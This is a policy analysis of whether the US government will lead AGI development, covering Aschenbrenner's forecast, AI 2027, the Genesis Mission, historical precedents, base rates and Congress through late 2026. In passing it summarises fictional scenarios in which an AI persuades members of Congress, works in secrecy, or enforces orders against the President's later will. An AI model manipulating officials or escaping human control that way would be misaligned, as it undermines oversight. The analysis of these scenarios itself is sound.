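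Other Metaculus questions come closer to Aschenbrenner's prediction. In November 2025, users gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). The deadline matches the end of his predicted window, but the question might resolve "yes" if the government took over just one small company.

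*When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) concerns the launch of a project, whether or not it succeeds. In October 2025, the median answer was November 2027, and a year later it was February 2028. Both dates fall inside Aschenbrenner's window. The users who answered these questions aren't all the same people, but together their answers suggest that a big government project may well start and then lose to a private company.

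### Does the project in AI 2027 count?

IAPS cites AI 2027 as a prominent prediction that the government will partner closely with the leading lab and control important training and deployment decisions. Whether this amounts to a government-led project depends on the date in the scenario.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's progress multiplier reaches 10x in June 2027, so its model at that point is roughly an AIR-10 system. The government can't yet decide when OpenBrain starts or stops training, so the answer to the workshop's question in this scenario is "no", whatever happens later. The workshop's 34% forecast that the government would lead is no evidence against the scenario, because it falls in the other 66% of cases.

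The Oversight Committee of October 2027 is harder to classify. It can stop the use of Agent-4 and presumably has a say in the next training run. But the workshop's definition requires the government to have that authority, and the committee includes company executives. AI 2027 doesn't specify how many of the ten seats officials hold. If they held six, the government could reasonably be said to control development. The committee would probably still fail the second requirement, because OpenBrain keeps the model and the government has no separate copy that it can deploy without the committee's approval.

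The enlarged committee in the slowdown ending comes closer to a government-led project. It brings several labs together, much like the workshop's consortium, and the President is a member. But the AIs put the committee's formal orders above the President's, so he may not be able to use the AIs as he sees fit. The project counts as government-led only if the committee counts as part of the government, and no law makes it part of the government.

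### The Genesis Mission

The real program that sounds most like The Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project when it began, but its purpose is different. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", which would give researchers AI, supercomputers and better data. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade.

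By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The first year's 297 projects cover subjects such as fusion energy, health and space.

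For frontier models, the Genesis Mission meets neither part of the workshop's definition. It doesn't decide when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google starts or stops a training run, and it uses private AI on the companies' terms. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes researchers who used Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer code, through an early-access program. Project teams usually keep ownership of what they invent and give the government the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. This arrangement might satisfy the second part of the definition if a team invented an AIR-10 system, but none of the projects appears to be trying to build one.

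A national laboratory could train its own model under the program, in which case the government would control the model's development and have the finished model. But the model would count in the workshop's question only if it reached AIR-10 before any private lab's model did. Four workshop participants thought government labs were too far behind to do this.

The Genesis Mission and The Project also differ in funding. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Even if the agencies spent their $5 billion in a single year, they would spend only a twentieth of that amount. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and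 quantum office. The Senate's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, and Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend at least 2,000 times as much on The Project. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has also had to deny reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

The New Atlantis described Stargate, a datacenter venture led by OpenAI, as a step toward The Project. Stargate's yearly investment was close to the Manhattan Project's at its peak, adjusted for inflation. But Stargate is private, and its owners control which models are trained there. The Pentagon's agreements for AI on classified networks let it use models but give it no control over their development. The Super Intelligence Force only coordinates federal policy and consults with companies and the public.

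A program's name can be misleading. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) refers to scientific projects that use AI. By early December 2026, no publicly known federal program met the workshop's definition.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner thinks the government *should* combine the labs, preferably a couple of years before superintelligence, so that there is time to secure them and prepare officials. A single project could also be more careful. If five labs are racing and one pauses for three months of safety work, another may overtake it. A merged project with a six-month lead over China could spend three months on safety and still be ahead.

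Forethought, a research organization, tentatively reached the opposite conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It worried mainly that a single project would concentrate too much power. Several labs can check one another, and customers and governments can turn to a competitor if one behaves badly. Forethought also doubted that centralizing would slow the race overall, because China might respond to an American national project by speeding up its own. It considered the effect on security unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard than several but also a more valuable target.

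Aschenbrenner responds to concerns about concentrated power by arguing that elections, courts and the military chain of command have restrained the American government for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements failed their first test. He gives the example of generals who refuse illegal orders, but that safeguard fails if AIs replace the people who might refuse. He himself warns that a company's chief executive wouldn't need employees' help to seize power, and this applies equally to a President.

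The independent board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed would make an accident less likely, and its rules would be easier to enforce in a single project than in five competing ones. But the board would deal only with technical safety, so people who fear a dictatorship more than an accident would still have good reason to prefer several labs.

The disagreement therefore depends heavily on which danger is greater. If AIs are very likely to escape human control, the extra time that a merged project could spend on safety may justify the concentration of power. If making AIs safe is fairly easy, the main question is who will command them, and the case for several projects is stronger. The government may have to choose before it knows which is true. It could keep the labs separate for now and merge them later, whereas the leaders of a merged project would probably resist breaking it up. Aschenbrenner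 would reply that waiting is also risky, because China may already have the weights by the time the government steps in.

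## Historical analogies for US behavior toward advanced AI

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of The Project partly on history. The United States built a national program around the atomic bomb, so he expects it to do something similar for superintelligence. Anyone who uses an analogy to support a forecast has to identify a feature that the two cases share and explain how it caused the earlier outcome. Being powerful is not enough, because electricity is also powerful and mostly stayed in private hands. The threat that an enemy may build the weapon first is a better candidate, since it gives officials a reason to act and anyone can ask whether it applies to AI.

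Fear of a foreign rival could lead the US government to respond differently to AI than it did to the atomic bomb. The government built its own bomb because it feared a German one and no company was building one. Officials with the same fear about Chinese AI could instead buy AI from an American lab.

Forecasters differ in how much they rely on historical analogies. Situational Awareness uses the atomic bomb to predict a government AI project and Covid to predict how suddenly it will start. The AI Futures Project compares its task to predicting a third world war, but says superhuman AI is "an even larger departure from past case studies". It based its depiction of the government mainly on judgment and exercises.

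| Case | From warning to action | Money | Who owned the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 years, from Einstein's letter to the Army program | About $2 billion, 0.4% of GDP at its peak | The government |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | 1 year, from Hiroshima to the law | Mostly plants the government had already paid for | The government, by law |
| Sputnik and Apollo | 10 months to the law creating NASA, over 3½ years to the Moon goal | NASA peaked at about 0.8% of GDP | The government, with contractors as builders |
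| Operation Warp Speed | 4 months, from the virus's genome to the program | Roughly $18 billion | Companies |
| Railroads, 1917 | Almost 9 months, from the declaration of war to the takeover | Guaranteed payments to owners, and losses of over $1 billion | Shareholders, while the government ran the lines |

### The atomic bomb and the law that followed

Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in August 1939, and the Army set up its bomb program in August 1942. Szilard, who drafted the letter, thought slow officials had cost the project at least a year. According to Aschenbrenner, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the finding for months. The full-scale American effort began in December 1941.

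The Army program began three years after Einstein's letter, but the full-scale effort began only nine months after the British finding. Forecasters should expect a long wait if they think today's evidence about superintelligence resembles the letter, and action within months if they think it resembles the British finding.

In the Manhattan Project analogy, the shared cause is fear that a rival will get a decisive weapon first. Officials organized the larger atomic bomb effort on December 6, 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, so the United States did not have to be formally at war to begin it. But much of the world was already at war, and no similar war is pushing the government toward an AI project in 2026.

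*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and treats this as a reason for more government involvement. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for that purpose, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The project is better evidence that officials would want secrecy than that they would achieve it.

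After the war, Congress made the government's control permanent through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) describes a ban on private training of frontier models as the AI equivalent of the ban on private nuclear weapons.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 soon after Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons could do, and it might act as quickly after a comparable demonstration by an AI. But the act took little private property, because the government already owned the plants. A similar law for AI would take away companies' main business and affect millions of customers.

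The government's nuclear monopoly was also narrower and shorter than the analogy suggests. After eight years, in 1954, Congress let companies own reactors, though weapons stayed with the government. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow the same path, with private civilian uses once the initial danger has passed. But eight years would be a very long wait for AI companies that already have customers.

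### Sputnik and Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA the following July. The goal of a Moon landing came in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit.

A rival's public success caused both steps. People could tell that the Soviet Union was ahead without classified information or technical training. The analogy would be strongest if a Chinese lab released a model clearly better than any American one.

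A weaker version of the Sputnik shock has already happened. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, though R1 came close to the best American models without overtaking them. President Trump created the Genesis Mission ten months later, about as long as Congress and Eisenhower took to create NASA after Sputnik. But the mission leaves frontier models to the companies, and there is little reason to think that R1 caused it.

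The Apollo program is better evidence of how much the US government can afford to spend on AI than of what it will do. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts NASA's peak spending at 0.8% of GDP, a share equal to about $244 billion today. Aschenbrenner's figure for Apollo is half that, probably because Berg and Ho counted NASA's whole budget. Berg and Ho used their figure to estimate how much computing power a national AI project could buy, and did not predict that the government would start one.

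### Covid-19 and Operation Warp Speed

Aschenbrenner bases his Covid analogy on the shutdowns and emergency spending of March 2020. AI and Covid share exponential growth, which officials ignored until the danger was close. Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine program, is a separate precedent with different lessons. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the program began in May, and regulators authorized the first vaccine in December.

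Operation Warp Speed left companies in control of their Covid vaccine technology. The government paid for trials and factories, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* takes the program as its model. It says the federal government has no large role in building AI systems, but argues that Silicon Valley needs the government's help against spies.

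Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine program, worked by removing the financial risk of building factories before trial results were in. Vaccine companies might otherwise have waited, whereas AI companies already build datacenters for models they have not trained. The program also shows only how the government behaves when it wants a technology sooner, so it is a poor guide to what officials would do if they thought an AI was dangerous and wanted to delay it.

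### The railroads in 1917

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917. The railroads set up a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily, but by winter freight cars had backed up across the eastern states. President Wilson took control of the railroads in late December. Congress later promised the owners a yearly payment based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The owners got their lines back in March 1920.

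TBPN Digest mentions this railroad takeover only in passing, but it is probably the closest precedent for the consolidation in AI 2027. Private companies owned the equipment and employed the staff, voluntary coordination failed, and the President combined competitors' facilities during an emergency. It also suggests that the voluntary accord of September 2026 may not prevent harsher measures if it fails as visibly as the railroads' board did.

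A 1916 law expressly let President Wilson take over transportation systems in wartime, a legal advantage that the President in AI 2027 lacks. The railroad payment formula would also be hard to copy, because a lab that had lost money for three years would get nothing, no matter how highly investors valued it. And a lab's value depends on researchers who may leave, whereas railroad workers knew how to run trains under any owner.

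In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee appears eight months after the February 2027 briefing, and the consolidation comes after nine. Both times are within the range of the historical cases. In a faster example from TBPN Digest's list, Congress took about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to pass the law that replaced private airport screeners with a federal agency.

People remember all these cases because the government acted, so the cases can't show how often a warning leads to action. The OPM breach was also a serious warning, but it did not lead the government to take over any company.

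### From single cases to reference classes

A reference class is a group of past cases that share a relevant feature with the one being forecast. The fraction of those cases with a given outcome serves as a starting estimate of its probability. This avoids relying on one memorable case, but the forecaster still has to choose the group.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the 35 American innovations that the IAPS workshop's organizers sorted into five classes. The organizers applied the workshop's definition of a government-led project to each innovation.

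| Class | Government-led | Why AI might belong | What weakens the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It affects many industries | The class mixes very different inventions |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | It is difficult, with an uncertain payoff | Investors already accept the risk |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It has civilian and military uses | Both companies and governments want it |
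| Megaprojects | 78% | It may need vast sums | Companies can raise those sums |
| Past AI | 23% | Private development may continue | Earlier systems mattered much less to the military |

The plain average is:

(40 + 63 + 57 + 78 + 23) / 5 ≈ 52%

The workshop's forecasting tool gave a 59% chance of government leadership when every class was weighted equally. This figure differs from the average because the tool used a linear regression. The regression estimates how much belonging to each class changes that chance, then predicts the chance for a technology with AI's features. The 90% interval was wide, from 21% to 88%.

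Participants saw this tool and still gave an average of 34%. To get that figure from the class shares alone, a forecaster would have to rely mostly on past AI. The other four classes average 59.5%, so past AI would need about 70% of the weight:

0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 59.5% ≈ 34%

That weighting is defensible if one thinks the structure of the AI industry matters more than AI's cost or military value. Using the same historical record, a forecaster who gave megaprojects 70% of the weight and split the rest equally would get about 68%.

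Megaprojects also show why a class, like a single analogy, needs a causal explanation. These are projects that cost more than 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion today. The organizers suggested that governments lead them because they have more money than any company. If companies can afford an AI project of that size, this reason for government leadership doesn't apply. Without megaprojects, the plain average falls to about 46%. Yet participants who said which class had raised their estimates cited megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice, and ambitious science and engineering once.

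The choice of countries also matters. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* found a base rate of only 28%, or 7.7 out of 27.5 innovations, with fractions for shared control. The paper used three of the workshop's categories (general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use), whose shares in the workshop data average 53%. The two estimates are not independent, because the paper's cases came from Bill Anderson-Samways, who co-wrote the workshop report. Unlike the workshop data, the 28% includes foreign inventions such as the automobile, which the American government could hardly have led. Leaving those out suits the workshop's question about an AI built in the United States. The definitions of control also differ.

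Within the same set of cases, the rate was 35% for the world wars and the Cold War and 19% for other years. It was 38% for technologies costing the equivalent of at least $1 billion and 24% for cheaper ones. These differences suggest more government control of AI if rivalry with China continues, but the expensive group has only eight cases. Some of the coding is also debatable. The study gives the government a third of the credit for the computer and, by its own account, didn't date inventions at a consistent stage of development. The airplane counts as private if it is dated to the Wright brothers, but not if it is dated to the first American jet, which Bell built for the Army Air Forces.

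Participants had good reasons to stay below the tool's 59%. The historical shares describe how technologies ended up, but a forecaster in 2025 also knew that private labs were far ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies were ahead at a similar stage in 40% of the cases that became government-led and 90% of those that stayed private. Starting from 52%, the chance of a government-led project would then fall to about a third:

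(0.52 × 0.4) / (0.52 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9) ≈ 33%

Another reason is that AIR-10 might arrive before the government had organized a project, if that took anywhere near as long as it did for the bomb. But people can also use "this case is different" to defend whatever they already believed, and the participants' final estimates stayed close to their first ones. The 34% probably reflects mainly their judgment about AI, with history as a modest influence.

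They put the probability of military or intelligence control at 46% without being able to consider the historical data, which the organizers had not yet analyzed on that point. The average across the classes turned out to be 77%.

### Private staff, hardware and capital

The biggest difference from most of these precedents is that companies already have what a government project would need. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, contrast AI with nuclear weapons, space travel, stealth aircraft, personal computing and the internet, which grew out of government programs or depended heavily on public support. They say private companies have scaled up AI with remarkably little government direction or money.

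In 1942 the US government could offer physicists something they couldn't get elsewhere, because a bomb had no other customer and only the government would pay for the enormous plants that separated uranium and made plutonium. AI researchers can already use the best computers at a private lab. If the government took over their employer, some might move to another company or abroad. One workshop participant thought there was little precedent for government laboratories leading in information technology, and claimed that those laboratories are now smaller and less well funded than they used to be.

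A government AI project would no longer stand out for how much it spends. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, the government would spend about $122 billion a year today. In July 2025, Berg and Ho projected from Nvidia's sales that, without a national project, American AI hardware would cost an average of about $230 billion a year over the next few years, which is close to NASA's peak as a share of GDP. AI 2027 similarly assumes that a single fictional company, OpenBrain, has $200 billion worth of computing hardware in 2026, though it took several years to accumulate.

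Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the hardware alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring future training runs forward by about a year. With spending at Apollo's level and enough electricity, they thought a project could train a model using 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. They assumed that political support would be ample and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby power plants. The Act no longer includes requisition authority, so that part of the plan would need another legal basis.

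*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the government doesn't need to own a technology to use it in war. Every tank factory needs electricity, but the government mostly buys electricity from companies, as it does steel and computing. The essay predicts the same for AGI if it becomes an input to thousands of products. It also raises the question of which hard step in developing AGI the United States could keep China from reproducing. For the bomb, producing the uranium and plutonium was a good candidate.

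The electricity analogy fits model weights badly because a country could steal a frontier model by copying a file, which it couldn't do with a power industry, and one copy might automate the thief's research. The analogy works best if many companies have similar models and the models' value comes from the products built around them. If one lab has a model far ahead of the rest, as OpenBrain does, officials have more reason to treat that model as a weapon.

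Private ownership also doesn't rule out government control. Wilson took over the railroads in 1917 even though private companies had the staff, equipment and capital. His government had to deal with hundreds of companies, while today's has only a few frontier labs to persuade or compel. CNAS noted in May 2026 that the concentration of market power in AI affects how well the government can guide AI development. Officials have fewer negotiations when there are only a few labs, but it is also harder to replace a lab that refuses.

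The R Street Institute cites different history to oppose such control. It argues that licensing and price rules in communications protected regional and national monopolies for much of the past century, while the internet flourished with fewer restrictions. But this is evidence about the effects of control, and it makes a government takeover less likely only if officials find it persuasive. Wilson's government went on to take over the telephone and telegraph companies in 1918.

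Private development also changes when the government would need to act. In the 1940s, the Army took almost three years to go from starting its program to testing a bomb, so it had to start early. An AI company will already have a working model when officials decide they want it, and copying the weights could take only hours. But if the government waited until then, it would have had no say in how the company trained the model.

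## Congress in dated scenarios

Congress passed the laws behind several of those precedents. In the AI scenarios, it does much less and usually acts after the White House or a company has acted.

### What Congress does in the stories

AI 2027 describes Congress in more detail than the other three scenarios, but its whole part fits in a short table.

| Date | Ending | What happens | Effect on OpenBrain |
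|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Both | Congress issues subpoenas, and many members, especially in the opposition, want to stop AI | Adds to the pressure on the White House |
| Late 2027 | Slowdown | Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers | None |
| December 2027 | Race | The most powerful members start using Agent-5 | Makes Congress easier to influence |
| March 2028 | Slowdown | The Oversight Committee expects Congress to object if it picks the next President | Helps persuade it to treat both parties equally |
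| September 2028 | Slowdown | The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs, and later loses | None |

None of these events determines what OpenBrain may train or run. In October, Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team, but the AI Futures Project describes no subsequent hearing. The payments, which resemble the Covid relief checks, help people who have lost their jobs and do not affect the research.

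In the race ending, Congress keeps all its formal powers but loses its independence. Almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day. It mentions what a certain senator wants and suggests working with her. People who refuse to use Agent-5 fall behind rivals who use it.

Aschenbrenner gives Congress one large job, appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. He treats the money as a result of alarm in Washington and says little about how the votes might fail. In Clymer's story, U3's secrecy leaves legislators little to decide, and in Laine's scene about safety findings, the State Department makes the choice.

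### Powers that could change the plot

The government can't spend money that Congress has not appropriated. AI 2027 mostly avoids the need for an appropriation because investors pay for the datacenters and the rival labs accept nominal payments for their computing power. If the labs had demanded full price, OpenBrain might have needed federal money, and the President would have had to ask Congress for it.

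In practice, it can be hard to get large AI funding requests through Congress. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a $350 billion defense package. It wanted to use reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass budget measures in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that even the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted that Congress left for the election with no clear path for the package. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for one year would cost more than twice the $46 billion requested.

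New laws could change who decides whether a model is too dangerous to use. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold OpenBrain passes in 2025. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under such a law, the Secretary could have stopped Agent-4 in September 2027 without a leak or a committee vote. The President could fire a Secretary who tried, so the bill's requirement to report incidents might matter more. It could have brought the safety team's warning to officials a month earlier.

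In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include accelerating AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 can do the first in January 2027 and probably the second.

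Investigations depend on who holds the majority, because the majority controls committee subpoenas. If the opposition ran the committees in January 2027, it could question OpenBrain's safety team nine months before the leak. But officials can resist subpoenas for a long time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. A company can't claim executive privilege, so its staff would probably appear sooner.

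The Senate could also refuse to confirm a Defense Secretary until the President shared what he knew about Agent-2. The President could then keep an acting secretary, generally for up to 210 days. If that period began at the February briefing, it would end in September 2027, when OpenBrain already has Agent-4.

Under intelligence oversight rules, some members of Congress would be involved much earlier than they are in AI 2027. The President has to keep the two intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence activities, though he can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. The Defense Department has to notify the armed services committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. Under either rule, a few members should learn of the cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027, and presumably of the theft that provoked them. They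 could demand a briefing on the model or threaten the program's budget, though they couldn't tell the public.

When a law that grants a power has an expiry date, either chamber of Congress can end that power by not renewing the law, and the President has no bill to veto. The consolidation of November 2027 would require Congress to have renewed the Defense Production Act. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks also needs renewal, and a House draft from June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

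A formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China agree in July 2028 to replace their AI chips, and the story mentions no Senate vote. The President could call the deal an executive agreement, which doesn't need a Senate vote. But an AI enforces the deal even against later orders, so the Senate could not easily reverse it later.

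### Speed and secrecy

Slowness is the easiest to document of the AI Futures Project's reasons for giving Congress a minor role. At a hearing in June 2025, Representative John Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. By early December 2026, 17 months later, congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defense bill, but it was still not law. In the project's scenario, 17 months is the time between the theft in February 2027 and the treaty in July 2028.

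Public alarm did not speed Congress up much. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress recessed without passing a comprehensive AI law. That month, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The inquiry came about seven weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, whereas Congress in AI 2027 sends its subpoenas in the same month as the leak. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, also proposed a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies behind those agents.

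Secrecy is a weaker argument, at least for the general danger. At the House Select Committee on the CCP's June 2025 hearing (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025), senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* to explain what AGI might do. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, warned that America could lose if it slowed down out of fear. Members thus heard both sides of the Oversight Committee's fictional October 2027 debate more than two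 years before it is set.

The legislators did not hear what any particular lab had built. Beall asked Congress to set up a classified program to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons, which could have supplied that information. Congress took a smaller step in its defense act for fiscal 2026, signed that December, which told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the military consequences of AGI. Legislators can therefore be well informed about AGI in general and know nothing about a particular system like Agent-4.

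### The fight over state laws

AI 2027 lists preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, among the favors the White House could do for OpenBrain. Companies have wanted preemption because they prefer one set of national rules to many state laws. In reality, the White House has struggled to deliver it, mostly because of Congress.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but it did not become law either.

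The President then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the President nor the agency has this power. Executive pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

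In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft known as the Great American AI Act. It would have written existing federal AI programs into law and blocked some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

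Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The July version would preempt state laws only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

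Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, as Keith noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). It did pass narrower laws, including the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. This record fits the deadlock in AI 2027, but deadlock hasn't always helped AI companies. Without a federal standard, they remain subject to regulation by the states, which barely appear in the scenario.

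### Chips, where Congress took the lead

Export controls are the best evidence that Congress can influence AI policy. In AI 2027, the White House tightens them in August 2027, and in the slowdown ending, the United States requires location tracking on all chips that December. In reality, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report that Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, made the records public in November.

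According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, both parties' lead negotiators cleared three chip bills for the annual defense act in early December 2026. Nvidia and the White House had got a weaker bill removed from the previous year's act. One of the new bills would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, another would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the third is Moolenaar's. A scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had added to the pressure. Congress was therefore again partly reacting, but to a problem it had already tried to address. The bills still had to pass with the defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

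An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would last until mid-2028. In AI 2027, a President who wanted to trade chips for Chinese concessions before then would need Congress to change the law.

Such laws can also outlast the reason for them. In 1998 Congress classified commercial satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. It did not give the President authority to relax the rule until January 2013. A former congressman who voted for the rule wrote in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the chip bills will have the same effect.

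### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and datacenters a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with datacenters, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about their electricity bills.

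The new Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029, which covers everything in AI 2027 from the theft of Agent-2 to the presidential election. The opposition will therefore run every committee during the scenario's decisive period. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) explains that from January it can issue subpoenas, block nominees and bargain over spending. Members have promised to look into many subjects, including how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, and Senator Mark Warner, who has proposed federal testing of AI models, may lead the Intelligence Committee.

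Passing laws will remain difficult. If all Democrats vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto". Datacenter legislation may be an exception. On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from datacenter costs. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, although the bill still faced amendments. A law on power supply could speed up or slow the growth in computing power that every scenario depends on.

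Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, did not rule out a special panel, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. If responsibility for AI stays divided among many committees, a lab may have to answer several sets of questions without any committee getting all the information.

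A new bipartisan AI caucus in the House plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents as they happen, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. It could help Congress understand an incident within days. But a caucus has no subpoena power, so a lab like OpenBrain could decline to answer.

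## The government as one actor or many

AI 2027 depicts Congress as too divided to stop OpenBrain, but it mostly treats the executive branch as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of aims. The story can therefore go from a new fact to a federal response with little argument in between.

### Where the texts assume unity

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the reality of the intelligence explosion "hits the White House" in August 2027. The White House understands what AI means for national security, believes it will lose to China unless it keeps going, placates the public with job training, and then concentrates on the arms race. The text calls the White House "they" and rarely specifies which officials hold these views. Aschenbrenner also treats "the government" as one actor when he predicts that it will be late and then take over.

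AI 2027 includes some disagreement within the government. In February, someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and other cabinet officials call the idea premature. In May, the President and his advisers agree that AGI is close but disagree about its implications, such as whether an economic crisis is coming. In August, hawks want tougher measures and get them. In October, the Oversight Committee splits 6–4.

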